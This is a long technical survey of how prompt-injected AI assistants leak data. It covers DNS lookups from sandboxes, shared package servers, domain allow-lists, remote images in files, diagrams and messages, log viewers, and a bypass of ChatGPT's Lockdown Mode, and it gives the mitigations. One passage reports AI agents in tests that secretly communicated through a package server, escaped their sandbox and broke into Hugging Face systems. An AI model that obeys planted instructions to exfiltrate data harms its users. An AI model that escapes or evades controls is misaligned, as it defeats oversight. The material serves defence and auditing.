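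Even a correct assessment can go out of date when a vendor adds tools. Atlassian has since added tools for Jira Service Management to its MCP server. Kira (2026), in *Claude for Jira Service Management*, a post for the software company eesel, counts twelve more added on 20 October 2026, for a total of 16. None of them posts a reply to a customer, but Claude can now create requests, change their status and decide approvals. A company's review of the server from September would not cover these additions.

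A rule that blocks tools by their verbs, as Cato suggested, could easily miss some of these. "Transition" and "approve" don't sound like writing, but customers can usually see the status of their own requests, so an assistant could signal to a customer by choosing a status, as it can by choosing a web address.

The people who can read what an assistant writes may change even when its tools stay the same. A developer may make a private repository public, which lets outsiders read everything the assistant has written there, or someone may add a guest to a project board. Lampson's description of storage channels included this kind of delayed reading, by programs that inspect the stored data later. If administrators enable actions one at a time, new ones stay off until somebody has reviewed them. Changes of audience need a separate check, ideally made by software each time the assistant writes.

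### What a confirmation has to show

Many vendors ask the user to approve a tool call before it runs. For example, AWS added confirmations to its coding assistant Amazon Q in July 2025, after researchers showed that ordinary network commands could send data out. In principle, asking for approval can stop any of the leaks above, because a person can notice that a salary doesn't belong in a proposed change to a game.

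A person approving a tool call can judge only what the approval dialog displays. Weng (2026) points out in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that coding agents write the summaries their users approve. In an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, a compromised agent describes a harmless action while a different one runs. The program around the model should therefore build the dialog from the actual call and show the exact text and destination.

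Even a dialog that shows the call accurately can leave out who will be able to read the text. The GitHub call named the repository, but the user had to know that it was public. A useful dialog would check this and display "Anyone on the internet will be able to read this" next to the text. In Jira, it would warn that the customer can see the comment. If part of the text looks encoded, the user can't tell what it contains and has good reason to refuse.

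The dialog also has to appear before the data leaves. Operator had three forms of oversight. On some pages, such as Outlook, it told users to monitor it. It asked questions in the chat, typically before pressing a button such as "Update". It sometimes stopped and showed a separate dialog when a task moved from one website to another. The most detailed of these dialogs explained exactly what Operator was about to do and why it was asking, but most gave only a general warning that websites might contain conflicting instructions.

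Rehberger's form got past these checks because they treated pressing a button as the risky step. Willison (2025) notes in *ChatGPT Operator* that the protection did not apply to forms that send data without an explicit submission. The server already had the email address before Operator might have asked about a button. Operator would have had to ask for confirmation before typing information from one website into another. That would interrupt many legitimate tasks, since booking a hotel also means entering personal details.

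OpenAI later gave its ChatGPT agent a "Watch Mode", which makes users keep the browser tab open on sensitive sites and pauses the agent if they leave it. This helps if the user sees the agent open an account page for no reason. It helps less at the last step, when the agent pastes an address into the attacker's page, because that page doesn't have to look sensitive and pasting takes an instant.

In the Kiro case, the attack required the user only to open the project and send a message, with no confirmation step. A confirmation dialog before the write would have shown a change to a settings file. To see that the change could leak data, the developer would have needed to know that Kiro would later make a web request based on that setting.

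People tire of frequent approval requests. Claude Desktop asked users to confirm each tool call by default, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that careful developers could have avoided the GitHub leak by checking each call. The researchers suspected that many users choose "Always Allow" instead, though they gave no figures. A user who does this for a write tool during harmless work also approves the tool's later calls, regardless of the text or its destination.

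It is better to offer "Always Allow" for reads that stay inside the company, and to ask for approval every time before the assistant writes anything an outsider can read. A developer who publishes a few changes a day will see few enough of these requests to consider each one carefully. A support engineer who answers hundreds of tickets will soon approve them by habit. For support work, it is safer to keep internal data away from the assistant while it handles a customer's ticket, so that little can leak if the engineer approves a request carelessly.

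## Code sandboxes described as having no internet access

AI assistants often analyse data by writing a program and running it in a sandbox. The program can read the user's uploaded files, and a stranger's text may have influenced what it does, so vendors often cut the sandbox off from the internet. "No internet access" in the documentation may mean only that a program in the sandbox can't connect directly to an outside server, but buyers who read it cross the sandbox off their list of outbound channels. In 2026 the security firm Check Point published two reports on data that left ChatGPT's sandbox without a direct connection.

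### Domain lookups from ChatGPT's sandbox

OpenAI described the environment where ChatGPT runs Python code as unable to make direct outbound network requests, according to Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026). The researchers tried to reach outside servers in the ordinary way and failed. OpenAI also had an approved way to send data out, a feature called Actions that lets a GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT that its builder can share) contact an outside service. The user first sees a dialog showing the destination and the data, and can refuse.

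The sandbox could still look up domain names such as `www.example.com` in DNS, however. It did so through a resolver, a server that does lookups for other machines. If the resolver doesn't already know the answer, the lookup works like this:

1. The program in the sandbox gives the resolver the name.
2. The resolver finds out which server answers for `example.com`. The owner of the domain chooses this server and may run it personally.
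3. The resolver sends that server the full name, then returns the answer to the sandbox.

The domain's owner therefore learns the full name, including whatever stands before `example.com`. A program can put private data in that part of the name, one piece per lookup, without ever requesting a web page. A firewall that blocks the sandbox's web traffic doesn't stop this, because the sandbox contacts only the resolver, and the resolver contacts the outside server. OpenAI's description was accurate because it used the word "direct", and this contact is indirect. Caching earlier answers at the resolver doesn't prevent the leak either, since each new piece of data makes a name that isn't in the cache.

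Domain lookups can carry enough data to leak most secrets, though Check Point calls the route narrow. A domain name can have up to 253 characters. The attacker's own domain and the encoding use some of these, leaving room for roughly 100 to 150 characters of ordinary text per lookup, so a page of 3,000 characters takes 20 to 30 lookups.

The researchers demonstrated the leak with a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms and asked for help. The GPT gave an ordinary-looking assessment, while the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the assessment. OpenAI doesn't let the builder of a GPT read users' conversations, but the leak bypassed that restriction. An attacker also doesn't need the whole document, because the model can pick out the valuable part and summarise it.

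The attack also worked without a GPT if the user pasted a malicious prompt into an ordinary conversation. After that one paste, the outbound channel was automatic and could leak each new message. Check Point Research points out that people routinely copy "top prompts" from websites, and that a promise to unlock paid features for free would give them a reason to accept strange-looking text.

DNS answers travel back into the sandbox, so the researchers could also send commands in and receive the results. These commands did not pass through the model, so its training to refuse harmful requests had no effect on them, and the results never appeared in the chat.

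OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself. It finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, before the report came out on 30 March. Check Point does not describe the fix. One option is to disable DNS lookups altogether. Rubrik Zero Labs, a security research team, found that Microsoft had done this in a Copilot sandbox. If the sandbox has to find a few internal services by name, the vendor can give it a resolver that resolves only those names and forwards no other queries.

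### ChatGPT's mistaken denial

During the medical demonstration, the user asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the uploaded data anywhere. ChatGPT confidently answered that it had not and that the file was only in a secure internal location.

A model cannot see the network traffic its code causes, only text such as its instructions, the conversation and whatever the code prints. Check Point Research explains that the model assumed its sandbox could not send data out directly, so it did not recognise the lookups as a transfer to an outsider that it should resist or ask the user about. In the ShadowLeak case, by contrast, Deep Research initially refused plain instructions to send personal data to an outside web address, probably because they looked like a transfer. Telling a model that its sandbox is offline when it isn't can therefore make the model less careful.

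The denial is weaker evidence about ChatGPT in general. The researchers wrote the GPT's instructions and don't say whether those instructions affected the answer. One conversation also can't show how often ChatGPT would give a false assurance. But a user who suspects an attack needs an answer that is reliable even if an attacker wrote some of the instructions, and the model can't provide one.

Auditors have the same problem if they ask an assistant whether its sandbox can send data, because it may repeat what its vendor has told it. A better test is to have the sandbox look up an unused name under a domain the company owns, then check the log of the DNS server for that domain. The company's website log would show nothing, since a lookup does not request a page. If the name appears in the DNS log, the channel is open. If it doesn't, the auditor should confirm that the assistant ran the lookup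 before concluding that the channel is closed.

### A package server shared between accounts

Code often depends on packages, ready-made software that programmers usually download from public collections. OpenAI ran an internal server that supplied packages to ChatGPT's sandboxes so they could install them without internet access. Check Point's second report, *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, published on 8 September 2026, shows how that server became a channel between customers.

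Sandboxes from different accounts could not contact each other, but all could reach the package server. Divya (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* that the sandboxes could also attach notes to the packages stored there and read notes from other sandboxes. A program could split a long text across several notes. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes the researchers calling the notes a "shared clipboard".

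An attacker first had to get instructions into the victim's session, through a shared conversation, a malicious prompt or a custom GPT. When the victim next asked an ordinary question, ChatGPT answered it and collected a task the attacker had left on the server. In the demonstration, ChatGPT took email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it on the server, where the attacker's own ChatGPT session retrieved it. The victim saw a normal answer, and the only sign of the attack was a label, "Talked to Gmail", which appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail.

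The attacker was another OpenAI customer, and the private data moved from the victim's ChatGPT account to the attacker's inside OpenAI's systems. The sandbox could not reach the internet, so a monitor on OpenAI's outgoing traffic would not have detected a transfer from it. Inspecting the planted instructions might not have revealed much either, because they only had to tell ChatGPT to fetch a task, which the attacker could change later.

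OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the server out of service, and Ofonagoro (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session*, notes that the channel was gone by the time Check Point finished its report. Another shared service might still offer a similar route.

OpenAI's own models had also used a package server this way, without instructions from an attacker. In its technical report on a July 2026 security incident, OpenAI says AI agents in isolated cybersecurity tests had begun communicating through an internal package server in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the result as a message board that reappeared after a wipe. The agents later used a separate flaw in the server's software to escape their sandbox and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT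 entdeckt* (2026), Check Point traces both cases to the same shared service and says it had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to the break-in.

### Why anything shared can carry data

A resource can carry data from one party to another if the first can alter it and the second can notice the change. If each party can alter the resource and notice the other's changes, data can travel in either direction. In 1973, Lampson described storage channels that work this way, and the notes on OpenAI's package server are a modern example.

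The resource doesn't have to hold text. A talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026), a security conference, described a channel out of ChatGPT that used login lockouts on a shared package server. When the server refuses logins for a while after too many failures, other users may be able to see the lockout, which is enough for a yes-or-no signal. Removing the permission to write notes would have closed the clipboard but not this channel.

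A vendor therefore has to check both whether two customers' sandboxes can connect to each other and whether anything one sandbox does can change what the other observes, including error messages, delays and the contents of a cache. A thorough check requires a list of everything the sandboxes share. The section on listing an assistant's channels describes a method for this, the shared resource matrix.

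The most dependable remedy is to give each account its own copy of the service. This takes more storage and is slower, because a shared package server downloads each package only once for everybody. Letting sandboxes read packages but change nothing takes fewer resources, and it leaves only narrow signals, such as lockouts and delays, for leaking data. Divya also recommends requiring explicit approval before an assistant uses data from connected apps. In the Gmail demonstration, a request to read mail during an unrelated task would have given the victim a chance to refuse, whatever channel the attacker planned to use.

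Customers can't inspect these servers themselves. They can ask the vendor two questions that a claim of "no internet access" leaves open: which services their sandboxes share with other customers' sandboxes, and whether code in a sandbox can change anything on those services.

### Claude Cowork: an approved service with other customers

A program may have to download a package or call an online service, so many vendors let the sandbox connect to a list of approved domains. This list can fail in the same ways as a Content Security Policy for images.

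Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work, in January 2026. Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer on the user's own, which can contact only certain domains by default. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after the release, reports the attack mentioned in the section on tool calls, in which Claude used an attacker's key to upload files through Anthropic's API. The API's domain was one of those the virtual machine could contact.

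A list of allowed domains can't prevent uploads to an attacker's account, because they go to the same domain as uploads to the user's account and differ only in the key. Anthropic could route these requests through a proxy that adds the customer's key and rejects any other. If programs in the sandbox don't need the interface, removing its domain from the list is simpler.

PromptArmor had some reason to call the problem known but unresolved. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) traces it to a flaw found in Claude Code in October 2025, which PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged but did not fix. Anthropic had advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive local files. Following that advice reduces what an attacker can steal, but it is awkward because Cowork is meant to work on people's files.

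TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine to restrict file access. Rentierdigital's personal blog post *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files* says an update in mid-February fixed part of the problem, but the approved interface was still a risk in March. These reports are thin evidence for how Cowork behaves now. A customer can test the current behavior by opening a second Anthropic account and asking Cowork to upload a harmless file with that account's key.

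The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that Cowork's web search and web fetch tools bypass the product's network controls entirely. Anthropic documents the bypass, but an administrator who has just shortened the list of domains could easily miss it. The administrator has to restrict or turn off those tools separately.

The list also does not protect against software already running on the user's computer. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (July 2026) reported that, on Windows, such software could lift the restriction. Anthropic does not consider this a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. That is reasonable with regard to theft, since such a program can often read and send the user's files without using Cowork.

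### Codex: read-only requests to a list of sites

When OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs in the company's cloud, a setup phase with network access first installs the software a project needs, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The agent then works offline unless the customer has turned internet access on. This was already the default when OpenAI introduced the setting in June 2025, and Willison called the approach sensible. OpenAI still documented the same default in September 2026.

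The order of the phases matters because the connection is already off when the agent reads the bug report or web page that might contain hidden instructions. An auditor should still check whether the agent can edit a file that the next setup will run. If so, instructions saved there in one session could be carried out when the network is available again, much as Kiro acted on a changed configuration.

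According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, customers who turn access on can restrict which domains Codex contacts and which methods, or types of HTTP request, it uses. For domains, they can fill in an empty list, choose a preset called "Common dependencies", or set no restriction. The preset is not the default. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Security*, counts more than 70 sites in it, including package collections and services that host source code.

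The limit on methods allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which nominally only read data. Uploading a file normally takes another method, so this limit would probably have stopped an upload like the one from Cowork. It would also stop the attack in OpenAI's warning to customers, in which a bug report tells Codex to run a command that sends the description of its latest code change to an outside server. But an attacker could rewrite the command to put the description in the URL of a GET request, and then only the list of domains could block it.

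With both limits on, the remaining risk depends on what outsiders can observe at the approved sites. An attacker learns little from an ordinary download from a package collection, but some collections publish download counts, so the owner of an obscure package might notice that somebody had fetched it. The choice of package could therefore leak information in much the same way as the choice among permitted web addresses, though the signal is much noisier. The risk is greater if a site lets its customers see the requests that reach their own pages.

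GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, by contrast, has a firewall that by default allows a recommended list of addresses so that the agent can download software. If the firewall blocks a request while Copilot is preparing a pull request, a warning appears on the pull request. These warnings help people notice an attack, but in a public repository they should not repeat the blocked address, because the address may contain the stolen data.

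Kiro's *Internet Access* describes three levels of access for the web version of Amazon's coding agent. The middle level allows connections to `amazonaws.com`, a domain under which Amazon's cloud customers run their own services and store their own files. If this includes subdomains, an attacker can rent space there and read what the agent sends. The strictest level, which Kiro recommends for tasks that need no outside software, avoids that risk, but it still lets the agent open pull requests, which anyone can read in a public repository.

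Finally, the software that enforces a list may overlook some traffic. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, October 2026) reports a flaw that the security startup AIR found in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product for running code in isolation. Its list restricted which servers a program could contact, but data could still get out through checks of certificates, the digital documents websites use to prove their identity. As with DNS in ChatGPT's sandbox, the gap was in a supporting step of an ordinary connection, so a test that only tried to open forbidden web pages could have missed it.

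## Files, messages and logs that send data when opened

A file created in a sandbox with no network connection can still leak data when the user downloads it and opens it in a program outside the sandbox. If the file refers to an image on an outside server, the program may request that image, and the image's address can contain private data, just as an image address in a chat reply can.

This makes the file a delayed channel. Writing it sends nothing, but another program contacts an outside server later, usually when somebody opens the file. A monitor that watches the assistant during the task therefore finds no outbound request.

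| Output | Program that makes the request | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Web page or small app | A browser, or a browser component inside another program | Someone opens the page or its preview |
| Document with remote content | The program that opens it, or a server that processes it | Someone opens it, or the server reads the saved file |
| Diagram with a remote image | The program that draws it | The diagram appears |
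| Diagram with a link | The user's browser | The user clicks |
| Formatted email or chat message | The mail or chat program | Someone opens the message |
| Log of the assistant's replies | The browser of whoever reviews the log | Someone opens the entry |

### Web pages and office documents

Web pages give an attacker the most options because they load much more than images. In autumn 2025, Johann Rehberger found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could write a web page and show a preview of it in the chat, with image tags removed. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes how he asked Copilot to write a page that loaded outside content in as many ways as it could. One of them, a style sheet that named a background image, got past the filter. Copilot's content security policy still limited where images could come from, but its rule for fonts was looser, and the preview loaded a font from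 Rehberger's server.

Copilot showed the page's code by default, so the user had to switch to the preview until Rehberger added a request for it to his hidden instructions. Copilot then opened the preview without a click. In one demonstration, the user only typed "hi there" to Copilot while working on a shared Word document, and the preview sent out the contents of an email in the address of a font it requested. Rehberger reported the problem (CVE-2026-24299) on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on 5 March 2026.

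An office document can leak data even if nobody opens it. In one of the three ReLeak attacks that Simonovich published for Cato AI Labs, according to Faisal, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in it. Microsoft's background processing later accessed the file, and the data left the organisation. Faisal does not identify the process, but file services commonly read new files to index them, scan them or make thumbnails. The leak was delayed, but it happened automatically. Microsoft fixed the problem on 11 November 2026, at least 83 days after Cato reported it.

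(The remaining ReLeak attack needed no file. As AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes, a documented block on outbound traffic from Copilot's code sandbox did not hold, so code could send data straight to an outside server. Microsoft rated that flaw critical and fixed it on 17 September.)

### Diagrams in Cursor and Microsoft 365 Copilot

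Mermaid is a notation for describing a diagram in a few lines of text, which another program turns into a picture. A box in the diagram can contain an image or a link. In 2025 researchers used Mermaid to get data out of two products, automatically in one and after a click in the other.

The automatic leak was in the code editor Cursor. According to Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE*, Rehberger put instructions in a source file comment and asked Cursor to explain the file. Cursor drew a diagram containing a remote image and loaded the image automatically. The image's address held an API key in one demonstration and Cursor's stored memories about the developer in another. Rehberger points out that the diagram appears all at once, so the developer cannot notice a long address while the model is writing it.

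Rehberger reported the flaw on 30 June, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. But in October, the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) listed another leak through images in Mermaid diagrams, affecting versions up to 1.6. Either the first fix was incomplete or a later version undid it.

The Microsoft 365 Copilot leak required the user to click a link. Security researcher Adam Logue hid instructions in an Excel document, according to a summary on the developer site daily.dev. Copilot fetched the user's recent emails, converted their text to hexadecimal, and put it in the link of a diagram that looked like a login button. The news site Red Hot Cyber adds that the user would think they had to click the button to see the document's sensitive content. Clicking it sent the encoded emails to the attacker's server, where anyone with access to the log could decode them.

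Microsoft had trouble reproducing the attack at first but fixed it by September 2025. Users can no longer interact with dynamic content in Copilot's diagrams, so the fake button no longer opens a link. This fix is stronger than filtering suspicious links because it works regardless of the address and the diagram still shows the same information.

### Copilot Cowork: a message to the user's own inbox

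Copilot Cowork is an agent in Microsoft 365 that works with the user's own permissions. Microsoft's documentation said that it asked for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting a Teams message. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, from May 2026, shows that it did not ask when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this. The attack works as follows:

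1. The user finds a skill online, which is a file of instructions for a type of task, and uploads it to Cowork. Five of its 81 lines come from the attacker.
2. The user asks Cowork to review what they worked on that week, and Cowork uses the skill.
3. The five lines describe a service that supposedly makes previews of documents. Cowork obtains a download link for each file and puts these links into image addresses on the attacker's site.
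4. Cowork posts a Teams message with the images to the user, without asking for approval.
5. The user opens the message. Teams requests the images, and the attacker reads the download links in the server's log.

The links were "pre-authenticated", meaning that anyone who had one could download the file without logging in. This lets a single image address leak far more data, because the link to a long contract can be as short as the link to a brief note. Limiting the length of addresses would do little to reduce the loss.

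The attack succeeded in all five of PromptArmor's trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be as low as 55% (at 95% confidence), but that would be enough for most attackers. The firm first let Cowork choose between two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and then selected the more advanced one, Opus 4.7. Opus searched more thoroughly for recent documents and leaked more of them.

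A careful user had little chance to notice the attack. Cowork listed its actions after the task but never showed the content of the message, even when the user clicked the Teams action. Cowork can also run a weekly review on a schedule, with nobody watching. The user would still have to open the message, but people have little reason to distrust a summary they asked for.

PromptArmor presented this as a risk of the product's design rather than a specific bug, and its report includes no reply from Microsoft. PromptArmor had separately told Microsoft about a flaw that let data leave Cowork's sandbox directly, probably the one described in its *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*.

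Administrators can block file downloads for a SharePoint site or for files with a particular sensitivity label, which prevents Cowork from obtaining the links. But users then can't download, print or sync those files, or open them in Word or Excel. The block also doesn't stop Cowork from copying text straight into an image address, so it suits a small set of very sensitive files better than a whole company.

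### OpenAI's log viewer: a blocked reply that leaked anyway

Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can read past conversations in a log on OpenAI's website. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes how this log leaked data that the developer's own product had protected.

PromptArmor built a mock tool for banks that check customers' identities. It combined a customer's personal and financial details with material from the web, some of which contained hidden instructions. The model followed those instructions and wrote an image address that included the customer's data. A second model that checked replies flagged and blocked this one, so the tool never displayed the image and no data leaked.

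The leak happened when a developer opened the log to find out what had gone wrong. OpenAI's log viewer displayed the reply as formatted text, including the image, so the developer's browser requested the image from the attacker's server. The request contained details such as the customer's passport and credit history.

Other ways of blocking images in the product fail for the same reason. A CSP on the developer's website doesn't apply to OpenAI's website. Removing the image from the reply before display, or showing the reply as plain text, leaves the original in the log. The bank could miss the channel even after testing the tool thoroughly, because the tool itself never loads an outside image.

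Blocking the reply may even make the leak more likely, because developers tend to review flagged replies. Users can flag replies too. PromptArmor shows an answer from the AI search service Perplexity that was left oddly empty after software removed an image. A user might give such an answer a thumbs-down, and a developer might then open it in a log.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 17 November 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handled such reports for OpenAI. PromptArmor supplied steps to reproduce the leak and answered questions on three days, but the report was closed as "Not applicable" on 4 December. PromptArmor then published its findings. OpenAI responded by confirming the flaw and said it had not seen the report because Bugcrowd had assessed it. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI reopened the report and said a fix was under way.

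PromptArmor's timeline records no completed fix. Developers can check the current behaviour by testing an image address on their own server in the log. They can also test it in OpenAI's previews of unfinished assistants, where PromptArmor found the same problem.

ChatGPT itself had been checking image addresses for almost two years by the time of the report (Willison, 2023). In April 2026, PromptArmor reported that Codex also displayed an image that the model had written, which submitted a user's emails to an attacker's Google Form. OpenAI has since fixed that flaw. Both cases fit Embrace The Red's warning that some teams in a company may not use a good safeguard the company already has.

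### Why reviews miss these routes

Companies usually assess one product at a time, but in these cases one product wrote the output and another displayed it. A reviewer of Cowork could reasonably conclude that a message to the user's own inbox reaches no outsider, and a reviewer of Outlook could point out that newsletters have contained remote images for decades. Neither reviewer would have considered what happens when Outlook displays a message that Cowork wrote.

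Remote images in newsletters are fairly harmless because the sender writes the image's address and already knows everything in it. When the image loads, the sender learns little more than that somebody opened the message. But when an assistant writes the message, the address can contain anything the assistant has read, including the contents of private files, and loading the image sends that data to the server named in the address.

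The same component can also behave differently in different products. Rehberger found that Copilot's CSP depended on which product Copilot was running in, so a test in SharePoint did not show what would happen in Excel. He argues that a vendor whose assistant runs inside other products needs an explicit agreement about who must prevent leaks. Without one, the assistant's developers may rely on the host's policy while the host's developers assume the assistant's output is already safe.

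Vulnerability reporting programmes can have similar gaps. Logue received no reward for reporting the diagram attack because Microsoft 365 Copilot was then outside the scope of Microsoft's programme. PromptArmor says prompt injection reports are often hard to fit into the usual categories.

### Repairs when writing, running and viewing

When the assistant creates a file, the vendor can remove remote content by embedding pictures in the file and converting diagrams to flat images. Allowing only a short list of harmless elements is safer than removing dangerous ones. Copilot's preview, for example, removed image tags but not style sheets or fonts. The vendor should also check the finished file, because code in a sandbox can write a document without using the assistant's normal export function.

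Links are harder to remove, because a research report needs them to cite its sources. A vendor could keep only links that pass a check on the whole address, such as OpenAI's comparison with a public index. That check would probably have removed the ReLeak file's link, which contained confidential data.

Small apps need a different repair, since a weather app is useless if it can't request a forecast. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that apps made in Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for documents and code, run in a sandbox that can detect unexpected communications and ask the user for consent. The request for consent comes when the app is about to send something, so it still works if the app has been sitting unused for weeks. But it relies on the user's judgement, and it protects only apps that run in OpenAI's sandbox. Someone who saves the app and opens it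 in an ordinary browser gets no such question. (The section on how vendors decide which channels to close covers Canvas under Lockdown Mode.)

The third option is a safe viewer, a program that displays content without contacting outside servers. It protects against remote content no matter which assistant wrote it. A log viewer loses almost nothing by showing only raw text, because a developer investigating an attack needs to see that text anyway. A mail program could block remote images in messages from an assistant. Servers that process saved files in the background can usually do so without internet access.

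Requiring user approval before Cowork messages its own user would be a weaker fix, because few users could tell whether the image addresses were safe, and a scheduled task may run when nobody is there to answer.

A company should start with safe viewers for its own staff, since these also cover files that already exist. It can't control how customers or partners open the files it sends them, so it should remove remote content from those files before sending them. To test either fix, an auditor can have the assistant produce each type of output with a harmless address on the company's own server, then open each output in every program that staff use. The auditor should check the server's log immediately and again several days later, because background processing may take time to reach a new file.

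## How vendors decide which channels to close

Vendors closed most of the routes described so far one at a time, usually after a researcher had reported a leak. In February 2026 OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that closes several together. To design it, OpenAI had to work out which features can carry data out, so the features the setting disables amount to the company's own list of outbound channels.

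OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). It first offered the mode on plans for large companies, education, healthcare and teachers, where an administrator assigns it to chosen members. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves.

### The features Lockdown Mode limits

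| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | Route this closes |
|---|---|---|
| Live web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages | Page requests that reveal data through the address or the choice of address |
| Images | Replies may show none, and ChatGPT may not fetch any from the web | Image addresses that contain private data |
| Deep Research | Off | The research agent's own page requests, as in ShadowLeak |
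| Agent mode | Off | Clicking and typing on websites, as in the Operator case |
| Canvas networking | Users can't approve network access for generated code | Requests from small apps that ChatGPT writes |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse | Requests for a file at an address that contains private data |

OpenAI calls these limits deterministic, meaning that ordinary code applies them every time, whatever the model has read. Where the company could not give a strong guarantee of this, it turned the feature off. This is probably why browsing is still available in a reduced form but agent mode is not, since ChatGPT can read a stored copy of a hotel's website but can't book a room on it.

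Stored pages give stronger protection than ChatGPT's usual public-index check, which still lets a site's owner see which known address ChatGPT opens. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses stored pages and sends no live request out of OpenAI's network, so the owner sees nothing and an attacker cannot spell out a secret letter by letter through the addresses ChatGPT opens. Fetching a page live whenever there was no stored copy would remove this protection, so users have to accept search results that may be old or missing.

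### What the mode leaves alone

Lockdown Mode does not change memory, file uploads or conversation sharing, according to OpenAI's help page. Uploads and memory don't send anything to an outsider by themselves. But an uploaded file can contain hidden instructions, and memory can preserve them, as Radware showed with ZombieAgent. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat, and instructions stored during a protected chat might then take effect in an unprotected one. Checking ChatGPT's stored memories before switching the mode off could catch such instructions.

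Conversation sharing is an outbound channel because other people can read shared conversations. But the user has to choose to share a conversation, so an attacker who controls only the model's output would still need to persuade the user to do so. Leaving sharing on is therefore reasonable in a mode meant to defend against prompt injection. OpenAI notes that workspace administrators can configure many of these settings separately.

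Codex is a larger exception, since Lockdown Mode has no effect on its network access. The cloud version works offline by default, so this matters mainly to customers who have turned on its internet access. OpenAI labels that setting "Elevated Risk", as it does a short list of other features whose network risks the industry has not fully addressed. The label describes the risk but doesn't block anything. A company that assigns Lockdown Mode to its engineers still has to check their Codex settings.

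The mode's effect on connected apps depends on the type of account. On personal accounts, it blocks live access and write actions that conflict with its protections. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* adds that connectors using synced data still work. In managed workspaces, the mode does not automatically disable every app. Administrators choose which apps, and which actions within them, to allow, using the grades described in the section on tool calls.

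OpenAI allows this flexibility because some critical work depends on apps. An executive in a managed workspace may therefore have more open channels than a home user with the same mode on, if an administrator has left a tool enabled that can write to outsiders' tickets. A restriction from a Lockdown Mode role still applies when another role grants the same capability, which gives administrators some protection against conflicting settings.

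OpenAI's list omits links in replies and files that ChatGPT creates for the user to open elsewhere, both of which depend on a click. OpenAI's ordinary checks on links still apply, but a user can ignore a warning. An auditor should therefore still count both as outbound channels for a company that uses Lockdown Mode.

### A preview that got around the mode

OpenAI says the mode should substantially reduce the risk of data theft but is not guaranteed to prevent it. The remaining risk may come from "enabled Apps, unforeseen combinations of capabilities, or newly discovered techniques". The mode also does not stop prompt injection itself, so hidden instructions in a stored web page can still make an answer wrong.

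Check Point found an unforeseen combination within months. When ChatGPT previews a web page it has written, it uses a sandbox that asks the user before the page contacts an outside server. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that ChatGPT intercepted the usual way of opening a pop-up window, but the underlying browser permissions still allowed pop-ups. A page could open a window in another way, and neither the sandbox's restrictions nor Lockdown Mode applied to what that window loaded.

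Duggan (2026) summarises Check Point's report in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*. In one version of the desktop app, a malicious custom GPT could send out the whole chat history while the user simply talked to it. Check Point described no real attacks. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, and Check Point published its findings on 5 November.

The preview feature dates from February 2026, the month OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode. OpenAI had covered network access from Canvas, which also runs code that ChatGPT writes, but data could still leave through the preview. The designers of a mode that limits individual features must reconsider it whenever the product gains a feature that can load something from outside. An application-wide rule that blocks every outside request unless someone has approved its source would be easier to maintain, but it would break more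 features and be difficult to enforce in a browser that the user controls.

### The argument over making it optional

OpenAI designed the mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and considers it unnecessary for most users. In a post that Willison quotes, Dane Stuckey, the company's head of information security, argued that the lost functionality is a worthwhile tradeoff for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle.

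The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. The mode also can't run alongside Developer Mode. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan holidays and has connected no private accounts would lose many useful features for little added protection.

Willison welcomed the mode, especially because its limits don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could fool. But he pointed out that its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. The default matters because most people never look for an advanced security setting, though OpenAI has not published how many have turned this one on.

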